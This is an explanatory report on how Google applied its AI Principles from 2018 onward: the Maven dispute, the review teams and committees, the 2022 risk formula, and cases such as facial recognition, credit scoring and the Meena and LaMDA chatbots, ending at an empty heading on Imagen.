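# Google's AI Principles reviews and the teams that ran them, 2018 to 2026

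## Background: Google's AI Principles and the teams that applied them

Google's AI Principles are the rules that Google published in June 2018 for its own work on artificial intelligence and rewrote in February 2025. The 2018 version listed seven objectives for AI projects and four kinds of application that the company said it would not build. Google created an internal process, the AI Principles review, in which staff checked planned products, models, datasets and customer deals against the rules. Several teams ran or supported these reviews between 2018 and 2026, and Google reorganised the teams more than once. A published rule has little effect on a company until somebody uses it to stop something, so the reviews matter more than the text. In particular, it matters who could block a launch and who could overrule them.

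### Project Maven and the staff protest

The Principles followed a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to interpret drone footage. Google won a contract on the programme in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that the software was meant to help analysts work through images from a fleet of 1,100 drones and so better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google took the work through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and its involvement became public only when two news sites reported it in March 2018. Executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

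Google defended its part in Maven as "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes", in a statement carried by CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*. Many employees didn't accept this. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures on their letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in April 2018, and the total later passed 4,000. In the letter, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), they asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

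On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract expire in March 2019. The protesters had asked Google to cancel it instead. Google had not promised to refuse other military AI work, and Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) noted that Greene's division was still pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. Pichai published the Principles on 7 June.

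A business head, not an ethics reviewer, ended Google's work on Maven, under pressure from colleagues who were willing to quit and to embarrass the firm. That kind of pressure became harder to organise. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former employee who had resigned over Maven as saying that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

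Accounts differ on when the drafting began. 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) dates it from the staff backlash, with the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin taking part. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) puts the start in 2017, as does the company's profile page *Jen Gennai*, about the manager who co-wrote the Principles and later led the reviews. The earlier date suits Google because it makes the Principles look like more than damage control. Probably some draft existed before the protest, and the protest then determined the timing and the clause on weapons. If 2017 is correct, Google was drafting the Principles in the same year that it signed the Maven contract, and the drafting did not stop it from signing.

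### What the 2018 text ruled out

Google still hosts Pichai's post, now with a note about the 2025 changes. Its seven objectives were that AI should:

1. Be socially beneficial. Google would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or belief.
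3. Be built and tested for safety, with monitoring after release "in appropriate cases".
4. Be accountable to people, who should have chances to give feedback, get explanations and appeal.
5. Incorporate privacy design principles, such as notice and consent.
6. Meet high scientific standards.
7. Be supplied for purposes that fit the Principles. Here Google would consider a technology's main purpose, how unique it was, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one.

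Then came the applications that Google said it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm".
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with human rights or with generally accepted principles of international law.

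The first of these is weaker than it looks because "overall" refers to net harm, so a product that hurts some people can pass if it helps others enough. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google said it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and would then build in safety constraints. It did not say how to measure "substantially", and it left the judgment to itself. This is the same balancing test as in the first objective, though it appears under a heading about things the company will not do.

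The weapons clause is tighter, though it's not clear that it would have prohibited Maven. The software's purpose was to interpret video, and Google had already described its share of the work as non-offensive. An opponent would reply that the software "directly facilitates" injury because its output helps people choose bombing targets. Both readings are defensible, so somebody has to choose between them. Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so its commitments fell well short of what the employees' letter had asked for.

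Kelleher (2018) criticized the wording as vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, on the day Google published the Principles. Six months later Google described them as "intentionally high-level", to leave room as technology and circumstances changed. That reasoning has some merit, since rules drafted against the background of a drone-footage contract soon had to cover systems that generate text. But Pichai had introduced the same rules as "concrete standards", and they can't easily be both high-level and concrete. The looser the wording, the more a decision depends on the person who applies it, and in the June post Google did not say who that would be. Google later changed the list itself, removing the weapons pledge in February 2025, as Nolan reported.

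### Three teams with similar names

The Responsible Innovation team handled the daily work of applying the Principles and made the first assessment of each case. A committee of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), took the hardest cases and those that would set a precedent. Google founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, when it announced the Principles, with about half a dozen full-time staff drawn from specialists it already employed. Gennai, the team's founder and head, had previously led user research in Trust and Safety, the division that writes and enforces rules against abuse of Google's products.

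Two other groups have names that are easy to confuse with Gennai's team.

| Team | Where it sat | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation team | A central team serving all of Google | Founded in 2018; Gennai led it until January 2024 | Ran AI Principles reviews |
| Responsible AI team | Google Research, then Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory | Brought together by 2021; moved in April 2024 | Research on fairness and safety |
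| AI responsibility team | Google DeepMind, then global affairs, the organisation for legal matters, public policy and lobbying | Reassigned in September 2026 | Responsibility work inside Google DeepMind, with about 90 people |

The Responsible AI team was the larger operation for a time. Google assembled it from dozens of research and technical groups, and in 2021 it was growing towards 200 experts, who supplied product teams with research and testing tools. (Google Cloud has yet another "Responsible AI" team, which advises business customers and is not the one in the table.)

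### What stands between a product and its launch

*Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in Google's handbook on keeping services running, defines a "launch" as any new code that makes a visible change to an application for people outside the company. By that definition, Google sometimes has 70 launches a week. Specialist engineers audit products against a checklist and sign off on those they judge safe to run. They try to keep the list short because, according to the chapter, engineers tend to sidestep checks they consider burdensome, especially when a deadline is close. At one point, nobody could add a question without a vice president's approval. The chapter is about server failures, but ethics reviewers presumably face a worse form of the same problem, because their questions are vaguer and the harms they look for are harder to measure.

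Legal, privacy and security teams also have to review each new product, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). The privacy review is backed by a 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. According to the FTC, the order required Google to have a privacy programme covering new and existing products, and an independent assessment every two years. EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022) lists the controls tested in the assessment for April 2016 to April 2018, including a requirement that product teams complete privacy design documents, which reviewers examine before launch. No comparable order required the AI Principles review. Google had set that requirement itself and could change it.

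Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes the ethics review as one part of a longer pre-launch process that also includes technical safety testing and the standard privacy and security reviews. Google's *Getting Approval*, a guide for staff who want to release open-source code, gives the clearest account of what an engineer does. The engineer opens an entry in a launch tool and clicks a button to request review from each listed approver. Lawyers also review code that collects data about users and sends it to Google. Anything that contains machine-learning code, trained models or datasets gets an additional check against the AI Principles. The engineer's manager usually decides the basic question of whether the project is okay to release at all.

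### Advising, setting conditions and blocking

The same launch tool lets a reviewer appear either as an approver or merely as "FYI", and the guide warns engineers not to switch anyone to "FYI" without specific instructions. The warning makes sense, because someone who only receives information cannot hold anything up. For ethics reviewers a slightly finer division is useful:

- To advise is to give an opinion that the product team may ignore.
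- To set conditions is to decide what the team must do before it launches, such as run more tests, add a filter or limit who can use the product.
- To block is to refuse the launch, so that it does not happen unless someone more senior reverses the decision.

Advice, conditions and blocks overlap in practice. A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a block, and advice from someone the chief executive trusts may work as a condition.

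On paper, the AI Principles reviewers could both advise on an application and veto it. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary from Google, says that they recommend technical tests, offer ways to reduce risks, and "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. Decisions that might affect several products go to the council of senior executives. In its early examples, Google reported that by December 2018 it had modified research on visual speech recognition to spell out the limits of the models, and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. However, Google chose which cases to publish, and these are weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a launch that an executive badly wanted.

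Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was building for China, is better evidence on that point, although its review covered privacy and took place before the Principles existed. In January 2017 Google assigned the review to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company. Zunger told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's China operations, wanted the review to be a formality and did not think that privacy, security and legal staff should question his product decisions. Zunger's group wrote a critical report of more than a dozen pages. He planned to present it to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed, and when it took place in June 2017 nobody told him or the security team. Three anonymous colleagues backed his account, and Google declined to answer questions. Zunger said that he could not in good conscience have signed off on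 the project as it then stood. The project continued without his approval, and in 2018 staff were still preparing to launch it in early 2019.

A Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider in December 2018 that Dragonfly was not among the first hundred or so reviews under the new AI Principles system either. The company did not explain why. A reviewer's power to block a project has little effect if the project is never submitted for review, or if the executives who could act on the reviewer's report meet without the reviewer.

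### The outside council of 2019

Google tried once to bring in outside advisers. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, then Google's president of global affairs, named eight members of a new Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The members were to meet four times that year and discuss hard cases under the Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

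Two appointments to the council drew immediate opposition. MIT Technology Review reported objections to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company making autonomous systems for the defence industry, and much greater anger over Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition against James, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company told Axios that it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions" (*Google ends controversial AI advisory board*, 2019).

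Losing the council deprived Google only of outside advice, because Walker's announcement had given its members no power to set conditions or block launches. Reviewers could still consult external experts, on human rights for example, when they thought it necessary, but Google employees still made every launch decision.

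## How an AI Principles review worked, 2018 to 2022

An AI Principles review was mostly a negotiation between specialists, who looked for ways a project could do harm, and the project team, which made changes to satisfy them. Somebody then decided whether the project could go ahead. *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports that Google reviewed hundreds of projects in the first year of the process. These included research papers and customer deals as well as products.

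### From request to decision

Google gave its fullest account of the steps to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in slides called *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020). A flow chart in the slides divides a review into intake, analysis, adjustment and decision.

Any employee could ask for a review of a product, paper, partnership or idea. The Responsible Innovation team also searched upcoming projects, including customer deals, for any that looked risky enough to need a review, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Teams that only wanted advice could go to office hours instead. Once a review began, the reviewers worked out which Principles applied.

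During the analysis, reviewers questioned the project team and estimated the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms. They then looked for precedents in their library of past decisions, a practice Google compared to case law. New decisions could be added to the library, and a run of similar cases could lead to a company-wide policy, as happened with software that imitates voices. Reviewers also drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index.

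A precedent helps a reviewer argue with an impatient product manager, because the reviewer can point to what Google decided last time. Google's precedents differ from case law in that outsiders can't read them and no independent judge hears complaints that reviewers misapplied them. Reviewers also consulted imaginary scenarios alongside the real cases. Employees on a six-month ethics fellowship wrote these scenarios, on subjects such as deepfakes.

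Precedents were of little use where the Principles themselves were unclear. More than two years after Google published the Principles, Google Cloud wrote that they "rarely give us direct answers" about how to build products. The clause on surveillance, for example, refers to "internationally accepted norms" without listing them. In 2022, four years after Google published the clause, the Responsible Innovation team worked with Google's human rights staff and the non-profit consultancy BSR to identify these norms. They settled on four tests from human rights law as a minimum: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Under this method, which Google was still piloting that year, a reviewer would then consider what the tool was for, whether its user was a government, a company or an individual, and which safeguards might help, such as a contract term requiring the customer to blur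 faces.

During adjustment, the project team ran technical tests and changed its plans in response to reviewers' recommendations. Reviewers brought in Google's own experts on privacy, security and fairness, and sometimes outsiders. Leaders approved the agreed safeguards, which then became part of the product's development plan. Presumably the product team carried them out.

*An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a Google post from 2022, gives three possible results:

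- approval
- approval with conditions or recommendations
- non-approval

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that most reviews ended in approval provided that the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. This outcome combines binding conditions with advice, so it is hard to tell how often the reviewers constrained a team.

Reviewers often required teams to publish a model card, a document giving a model's uses, limits and test results, or the equivalent "data card" for a dataset. The number of reviews that ended with one of these rose by 68% in a year. The cards are useful, but they are among the least demanding things a reviewer can ask for, because a team can describe a flaw in a model card without fixing it. In the same post, Google gave no figure for non-approvals.

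### Fairness testing

Reviewers often told teams to go through ProFair, short for "product fairness" or "proactive fairness" depending on the document. ProFair was a group within the central team that ran adversarial tests, in which testers tried to make a product treat some people worse than others or produce offensive results about them. It also checked whether training data represented a wide enough range of people. Before Google Shopping launched its Style AI feature in countries including India and Brazil, ProFair held local focus groups, which helped the developers find more varied images and clothing.

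The number of ProFair consultations doubled in 2022. Much of the extra labour came from volunteers called "Principles Pioneers", employees trained to advise on the Principles and stress-test products. Google had 75 of them at the end of 2021 and 423 a year later, in 98 "international offices". They volunteered during the fifth of their working time that Google lets staff spend on side projects, if their managers agree. This was a cheap way to get testers from many cultures, but managers could reclaim their time to meet deadlines.

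A ProFair test could show that a product failed for a particular group, but not how much failure was acceptable. Google acknowledged in 2021 that the question of how to define fairness for AI systems was "not yet fully answered". A product team and a reviewer could therefore agree on the test results and still disagree about whether the product was ready.

### Product teams, committees and the executive council

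Google described its system in 2021 as having three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams | Staff with expertise in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety | Deal with problems while building the product |
| Review bodies | The Responsible Innovation team, and committees for particular product areas | Carry out reviews and decide most cases |
| Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) | Senior product, research and business executives, in rotation | Decide escalated and precedent-setting cases, and set policy across products |

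Google had separate committees for different product areas because hospitals, banks and people with smart speakers at home face different risks. It created a Health Ethics Committee in 2020, with members from fields including bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business. In 2021 it added an informal "Health Ethics Cafe", where anyone in the company could raise a question at any stage of a project. The hardest questions went on to the committee. In 2022 Google added a dedicated review process for consumer hardware.

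Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two review committees. One reviewed the AI products that Cloud was building. Its members assessed each product's opportunities and harms under each of the Principles, discussed the product live and wrote a plan for bringing it into line with the Principles. The other reviewed early-stage deals in which a customer wanted custom AI. The product committee was known internally as "Iced Tea" and the deal committee as "Lemonaid" (Fortune, 2022).

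The deal committee had four members, all senior executives, and the strictest voting rule in the system. Every decision needed the agreement of all four. Because the rule covered "all decisions", one member could presumably stop the other three from either approving or rejecting a deal. Google added that cases were "escalated as needed", which suggests that a split committee passed the deal to someone more senior.

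Accounts of the committee's size don't match. A Reuters report carried by Euronews, *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), describes a deal committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, which voted unanimously against a lending project in October 2020. Most likely, a wide group discussed deals and four executives had the formal vote, since Google wrote in 2020 that the body had "a clear quorum structure". If so, the social scientists could argue against a deal, but the four executives had to agree to refuse it. Or Google may have changed the membership between the two accounts.

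The ATRC sat above all of these. Reuters reported that it had more than a dozen top executives and engineers. According to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, its members in late 2022 included Jeff Dean, who ran research and AI, and Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer. The council also handled urgent escalations, and it could order major changes to a project or stop it.

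The ATRC also looked at product plans. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it met to discuss Google's AI projects and went through products due to appear at the company's conference the following May. The executives who had to judge whether these products were safe enough were also discussing how Google would respond to a competitor, though the meeting may have been ordinary review work.

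### The 2022 risk formula

At first, reviewers assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of a project's best and worst outcomes. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team adopted an updated framework, in which Google defined risk as a function of three quantities:

risk = magnitude of harm × likelihood × frequency

Magnitude is how bad the harm is when it happens. Likelihood presumably means the chance of harm on a single occasion, and frequency how often such occasions arise. Google didn't spell this out and grouped both under "probability", so two reviewers could easily fill in the formula differently.

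Google asked reviewers to consider inherent risk, the risk that a product carries before any safeguards. This helped them decide which projects needed the most attention. A product that is safe only because of one filter has a high inherent risk, and a reviewer who looked only at the filtered version might not ask what happens when the filter fails. Residual risk is the usual term for the risk that remains after the safeguards, which the public would face.

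To find the harms in the first place, reviewers used a taxonomy based on a survey of earlier research. It was probably the one that Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) published in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, since most of them worked at Google and the descriptions match. They went through 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types:

- Representational harms, such as stereotyped or demeaning portrayals of a group.
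- Allocative harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly.
- Quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms, such as harassment or stalking that the technology makes easier.
- Societal harms, which affect institutions or communities, such as widening inequality.

A checklist like this makes a reviewer less likely to forget a whole category, but Shelby and colleagues warned that taxonomies can draw attention to some issues at the expense of others. About 80% of the articles they coded described more than one type of harm, so a reviewer who scores each type separately and adds up the scores may count the same harm twice.

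#### An invented example

Suppose Google wants to launch a phone feature that reads medicine labels aloud to people with poor sight. All the numbers are invented. People use the feature two million times a year. It reads the wrong dose once in every 10,000 uses and fails to read the label at all in 2% of uses. The reviewers ask that the feature stay silent when its confidence is low. Wrong doses fall to one in 100,000 uses, but unread labels rise to 3% of uses.

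An unread label is a nuisance, so the reviewers give it a magnitude of 1. They disagree about a wrong dose, which one reviewer scores at 500 and another at 50.

| | Wrong doses a year | Unread labels a year | Risk if a wrong dose scores 500 | Risk if a wrong dose scores 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard (inherent risk) | 200 | 40,000 | 140,000 | 50,000 |
| After the safeguard (residual risk) | 20 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 61,000 |

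The first reviewer concludes that the safeguard halves the risk, and the second concludes that it makes the product worse, though both have used the formula correctly and agree on every measurable fact. The safeguard reduces the total risk only if a wrong dose is more than about 111 times as bad as an unread label, which testing cannot determine.

The totals also don't show who is harmed. If most of the unread labels are in one language, the feature may be close to useless for the people who speak it, yet the total would be the same as if the failures were spread evenly. The formula has no cut-off either. Google hoped the framework would help it develop "clearer standards of acceptable risk", so reviewers presumably still had to decide whether 70,000 was low enough.

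#### The harm of not launching

Google also told reviewers to consider the harm of *not* launching a product. Its example was AI that helps specialists diagnose disease. Such a product may raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but without it some patients will keep suffering from a problem it could have solved. This instruction is reasonable, because a reviewer who counts only the harms of launching will tend to refuse too much. The people a refused product would have helped are unlikely to complain, because they won't know it was refused.

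The answer depends on a guess about what people would do without the feature. In the invented example, suppose that people with poor sight currently squint at the label and get the dose wrong once in 2,000 attempts. Over two million attempts, that makes 1,000 wrong doses, compared with 20 if they use the feature with its safeguard, so it would be hard to justify holding the feature back. If they instead ask a pharmacist, who makes a mistake once in 200,000 times, that makes 10 wrong doses, and launching the feature would double the number.

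The team that wants to launch a product probably knows the most about how people manage without it, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. Commercial pressure can enter a review as a respectable-sounding claim about what users are missing. The instruction would be safer if someone outside the product team had to supply the estimate.

### When a review was compulsory

Google's more detailed accounts suggest that not every new AI product went through an ethical review before launch. In 2021 Google "encouraged" all employees to engage with the review process, and the 2022 post said a team "can request" a review before launch. By contrast, the 2021 account said that a separate Privacy Advisory Council "reviews all projects". Google's public page *AI Governance reviews and operations* could be read as saying that every new AI product was reviewed, since it described a central team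 "dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI and advanced technologies before launch".

Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary" (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, carried by Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions they named were research papers and Google Cloud's reviews of its customer deals and products for release. The Responsible Innovation team also ran a mandatory "sensitive topics" review of AI research in areas such as biometrics, identity features and children.

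Google's own documents describe two more cases. Google checked open-source releases that contained machine learning, and in 2021 the ATRC ruled that no large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, should launch without a full AI Principles review.

| Type of project | Was a review compulsory? |
|---|---|
| Research papers | Yes |
| Google Cloud's customer deals and products for release | Yes |
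| Research on biometrics, identity features or children | Yes, as a "sensitive topics" review |
| Open-source releases containing machine learning | Yes, as a check against the Principles |
| Large language models | Yes, before launch, from 2021 |
| Other consumer products and features | Apparently not, unless the central team picked them out |

The last row is the worrying one, because it covers the products that most people use. The central team's search for risky projects was meant to catch those whose developers hadn't asked for a review. Google wrote that the team identified projects that "should require" a formal review, but it didn't say what happened if a product team declined. The central team also had to know that a project existed, and the secrecy around Dragonfly had shown that it might not.

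Teams working on Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant all requested voluntary reviews in 2022, and the experimental chatbot LaMDA went through eleven. A careful team had good reason to ask, since problems are cheaper to fix before launch. But a voluntary system works best on people who are already worried about their product. Developers who are confident or in a hurry are the most likely to skip a review, even though a reviewer would most want to see them.

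### Who could appeal, and why executives decided

The flow chart that Google showed the Japanese ministry and its full account of the system in 2021 both include escalation, but neither includes an appeal. In an escalation, someone passes a difficult case to a more senior body, whose decision is final. Google didn't say whether a reviewer who lost an argument, or a product team that had been refused, could insist on escalation.

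In practice, escalation probably favoured the product team. A manager whose product had been refused could take the matter to executives who already wanted the product to succeed, but if those executives rejected a reviewer's objection, the reviewer could go only to Pichai or the board. People outside Google had no right to take part in the process, although the fourth Principle promised a chance to appeal.

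In its 2019 report, Google came closest to explaining why executives had the last word. At that time, a group of senior experts advised on difficult cases, between the Responsible Innovation team and the executive council. Google wrote that these experts had "accountability and authority to make product or technology launch decisions". In other words, it picked them partly because they already had the power to decide on launches. By 2021 this group no longer appeared as a separate tier, but the ATRC, which included product and business executives, followed the same logic.

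There is a decent case for this arrangement. If a decision affects several products, someone with authority over all of them has to make it, or the separate teams will make different decisions. Executives can also be held responsible for the result, including what is lost when a product never launches. An ethics team with an absolute veto would face the opposite temptation, to block too much, because it would be blamed for a harmful launch but get no credit for a useful one. The ATRC also did sometimes hold products back.

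The objection to the council is that its executives had to weigh a product's ethical risks against business opportunities they were themselves responsible for pursuing. Google described the council's work in almost those words. This conflict of interest may not matter much when the opportunity is small, because the company loses little by refusing it, but it matters a great deal when the whole company is afraid of falling behind. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but he didn't think this was realistic and favoured external oversight. Google could have partly met the objection without outsiders, for example by giving the reviewers a vote on the council or a right to report to the board.

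### The move to the compliance office

In 2022 Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called this "a milestone moment" and said the change would centralise governance across all product areas. As part of the same shift, Google built the new risk framework using methods from the compliance office and from its enterprise risk management, and designed it to fit upcoming regulation in the United States and the European Union.

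A compliance office can be a good place for reviewers because it is usually separate from product teams, and employees are used to the idea that they can't ignore it. But much of that respect comes from the law, which backed Google's privacy reviews but not its AI Principles reviews. In 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and putting the team in the compliance office did not make the Principles legally binding.

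Around this time, Google began describing the reviewers' powers in milder terms. In 2020 it had told the Japanese ministry that the "central review team decides" any case that did not go to the executive council. In the 2022 report, reviewers "provide launch guidance", which might mean approval, approval with recommendations, or "more holistic rework". The report omits non-approval, which was still listed in Google's post from the same year. The omission may only be tactful drafting, since a product that needs a complete rework can't launch as it is. The ATRC remained at the top of the system, and the move gave the reviewers no new power to overrule it.

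## What the reviews stopped, delayed or changed before 2023

Between 2018 and 2022 Google refused to launch some AI products and attached conditions to others. The table sorts ten cases by whether the decision was advice, a condition or a block. Google or its managers described nine of them, and a former product manager made public the tenth, the refusal to release the chatbot Meena.

| Year | Proposal | Who decided | What followed | Type |
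|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A general-purpose facial recognition service | Google Cloud's product committee and the ATRC | Google withheld it | Block |
| 2019 | Celebrity Recognition, a much narrower service | The ATRC | Google offered it to vetted media companies | Condition |
| 2019–2020 | AI that judges whether people are creditworthy | Google Cloud's two committees | Cloud paused custom work of this kind | Block |
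| 2020 | New services that read emotions | The ATRC | Google held them back | Block |
| By 2020 | Open-source release of text-to-speech models | The ATRC | Google published research but kept the models | Block |
| About 2020 | A limited release of Meena | Google's leadership | No release | Block |
| 2021 | Launches of large language models | The ATRC | Each launch needed a full review first | Condition |
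| 2021 | A dataset for measuring gender bias in translation | AI Principles reviewers | The team published it, with a data card | Advice |
| 2022 | LaMDA, Meena's successor | The ATRC | Restricted demonstrations in an app | Condition |
| 2022 | Imagen, an image generator | Google did not say | No public release without more safeguards | Block |

### Facial recognition

Customers in a range of industries had asked Google Cloud for facial recognition. In 2018 Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to sell it as a general-purpose API, a service that other companies could build into their software for almost any use. The ATRC agreed and advised the team to work on narrower products. In his announcement that December, Kent Walker contrasted Google with "some other companies" that had gone ahead, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible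 use challenges*.

Google gave up possible sales but had nothing to withdraw, because it had never made the technology generally available. The block would last until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions", and Google didn't say who would judge when that had happened.

The narrower product was Celebrity Recognition, which helps media companies find famous people in their footage. Google launched it in October 2019 with the ATRC's approval. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, set out the restrictions:

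- The service recognised only a fixed list of several thousand people, such as actors and athletes, and customers could not add anyone.
- Google vetted each customer by hand and accepted only established media companies and their partners.
- Customers could use it only on professionally produced video, such as films and sports broadcasts.
- Celebrities could opt out.

Several of these restrictions match recommendations in BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019). Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR warned that Google knew little about how customers used the service and would struggle to tell whether they were obeying the terms, so BSR recommended that Google regularly discuss real uses with them. BSR reported how Google planned to carry out the other main recommendations, but not this one.

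The fixed list is probably the strongest of these conditions because it needs no supervision. A customer who wants to track a private person cannot add that person's face to it. But the rule about professional video works only if Google notices when somebody breaks it.

### Credit scoring and emotion reading

The creditworthiness cases are the best evidence that reviewers could cost Google money. In 2019 Cloud's product committee considered a product to assess borrowers but decided against it, concluding that with the data and technology of the time it could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee reaffirmed that decision in mid-2020. Customers kept asking for custom systems, and Google said the deal committee turned down "many" of these requests during 2020, which suggests that it approved some.

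The lending project that the deal committee rejected in October 2020 was one of these requests. According to Euronews, Cloud wanted to enter the credit scoring market, which it expected to become worth billions of dollars a year. The committee reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending decisions and so might repeat the discrimination in them. It then told sales staff to skip all deals of this kind until researchers had made more progress against unfair bias. The policy was still in force at the end of 2021.

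The committee refused a paying customer in a promising market, then extended the refusal to every similar customer. A cautious lawyer might have turned down the same deals without any AI Principles, because many countries ban discrimination in lending. The committee also told the sales team that Cloud hoped to build credit applications someday.

The ATRC ruled in 2020 against new services that infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures show feelings differently. Google had offered such a service since 2015, a tool that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Cloud's product committee did not put it under review until 2021, so for some months Google apparently refused to launch new services of this kind while it continued to offer an old one.

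### Publishing a paper but keeping the model

Reviews of research often ended in a compromise. In 2019 reviewers considered a paper on a text-to-speech system that could adapt to a new voice with much less data than usual. The method could help people who had lost their voices to illness, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate someone. The reviewers approved the paper because the method needed good recordings and listeners could still tell the copies from the originals. Google did not release the code or the models. After several similar cases, the executive council adopted a company-wide policy against releasing text-to-speech models as open source.

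Reviewers made the same compromise in 2020 over a study by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, who had found five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes. Google let them publish the attacks so that others could build better detectors, but withheld the model they had used. The compromise is sensible, though withholding the model mainly stops less skilled attackers, because a skilled one can often rebuild a system from a published description.

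The ATRC let research on large language models continue "cautiously". Its 2021 rule required a full review before any launch but set no standard that a model had to meet.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google was already refusing to release a chatbot, Meena, when the ATRC made this rule. Google engineer Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and his team wanted at least a limited release. Google's leadership refused on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, its product manager until 2020 (Fox Business, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, 2023). His account is more convincing than most of Google's own case studies because he had worked on the product and had no obvious reason to flatter the company's ethics process.

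Noam Shazeer, a well-known AI researcher, later joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access, build LaMDA into the Google Assistant, and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused. Pichai personally asked both men to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to start their own chatbot company. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons".

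Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed LaMDA was sentient and whom Google later fired, said the company dropped the plan after his conclusions caused controversy among staff. The ATRC reviewed LaMDA twice that year and decided to put testing and guardrails ahead of a quick release.

The public got AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental AI. According to Quartz's *Google's AI Test Kitchen chatbot will be invitation only*, Google first planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. By 25 August 2022, when the rollout began, members of the public could ask for access, and Google admitted small groups in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). 9to5Google described the app's three demonstrations. In one,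 LaMDA imagined a place the user named, and in another it broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was an open-ended chat, but only about dogs. Google filtered out offensive or dangerous text, and told users in New Zealand that its safeguards had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it" (Google, 2022).

These restrictions reduced risk, because a chatbot that talks only about dogs is less likely to give bad medical advice, and a failed filter does less damage when few people use the chatbot.

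The eleven AI Principles reviews of LaMDA are harder to interpret. Google gave this number in a July 2022 statement to Engadget, quoted in *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, and again in its report at the end of the year. Either Google had finished all eleven before the app opened to the public in August, or nobody updated the figure. Google also didn't explain what each review covered. If reviewers counted a dataset, a research paper and a demonstration separately, a project could have several reviews without anyone examining the whole product several times.

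### Imagen

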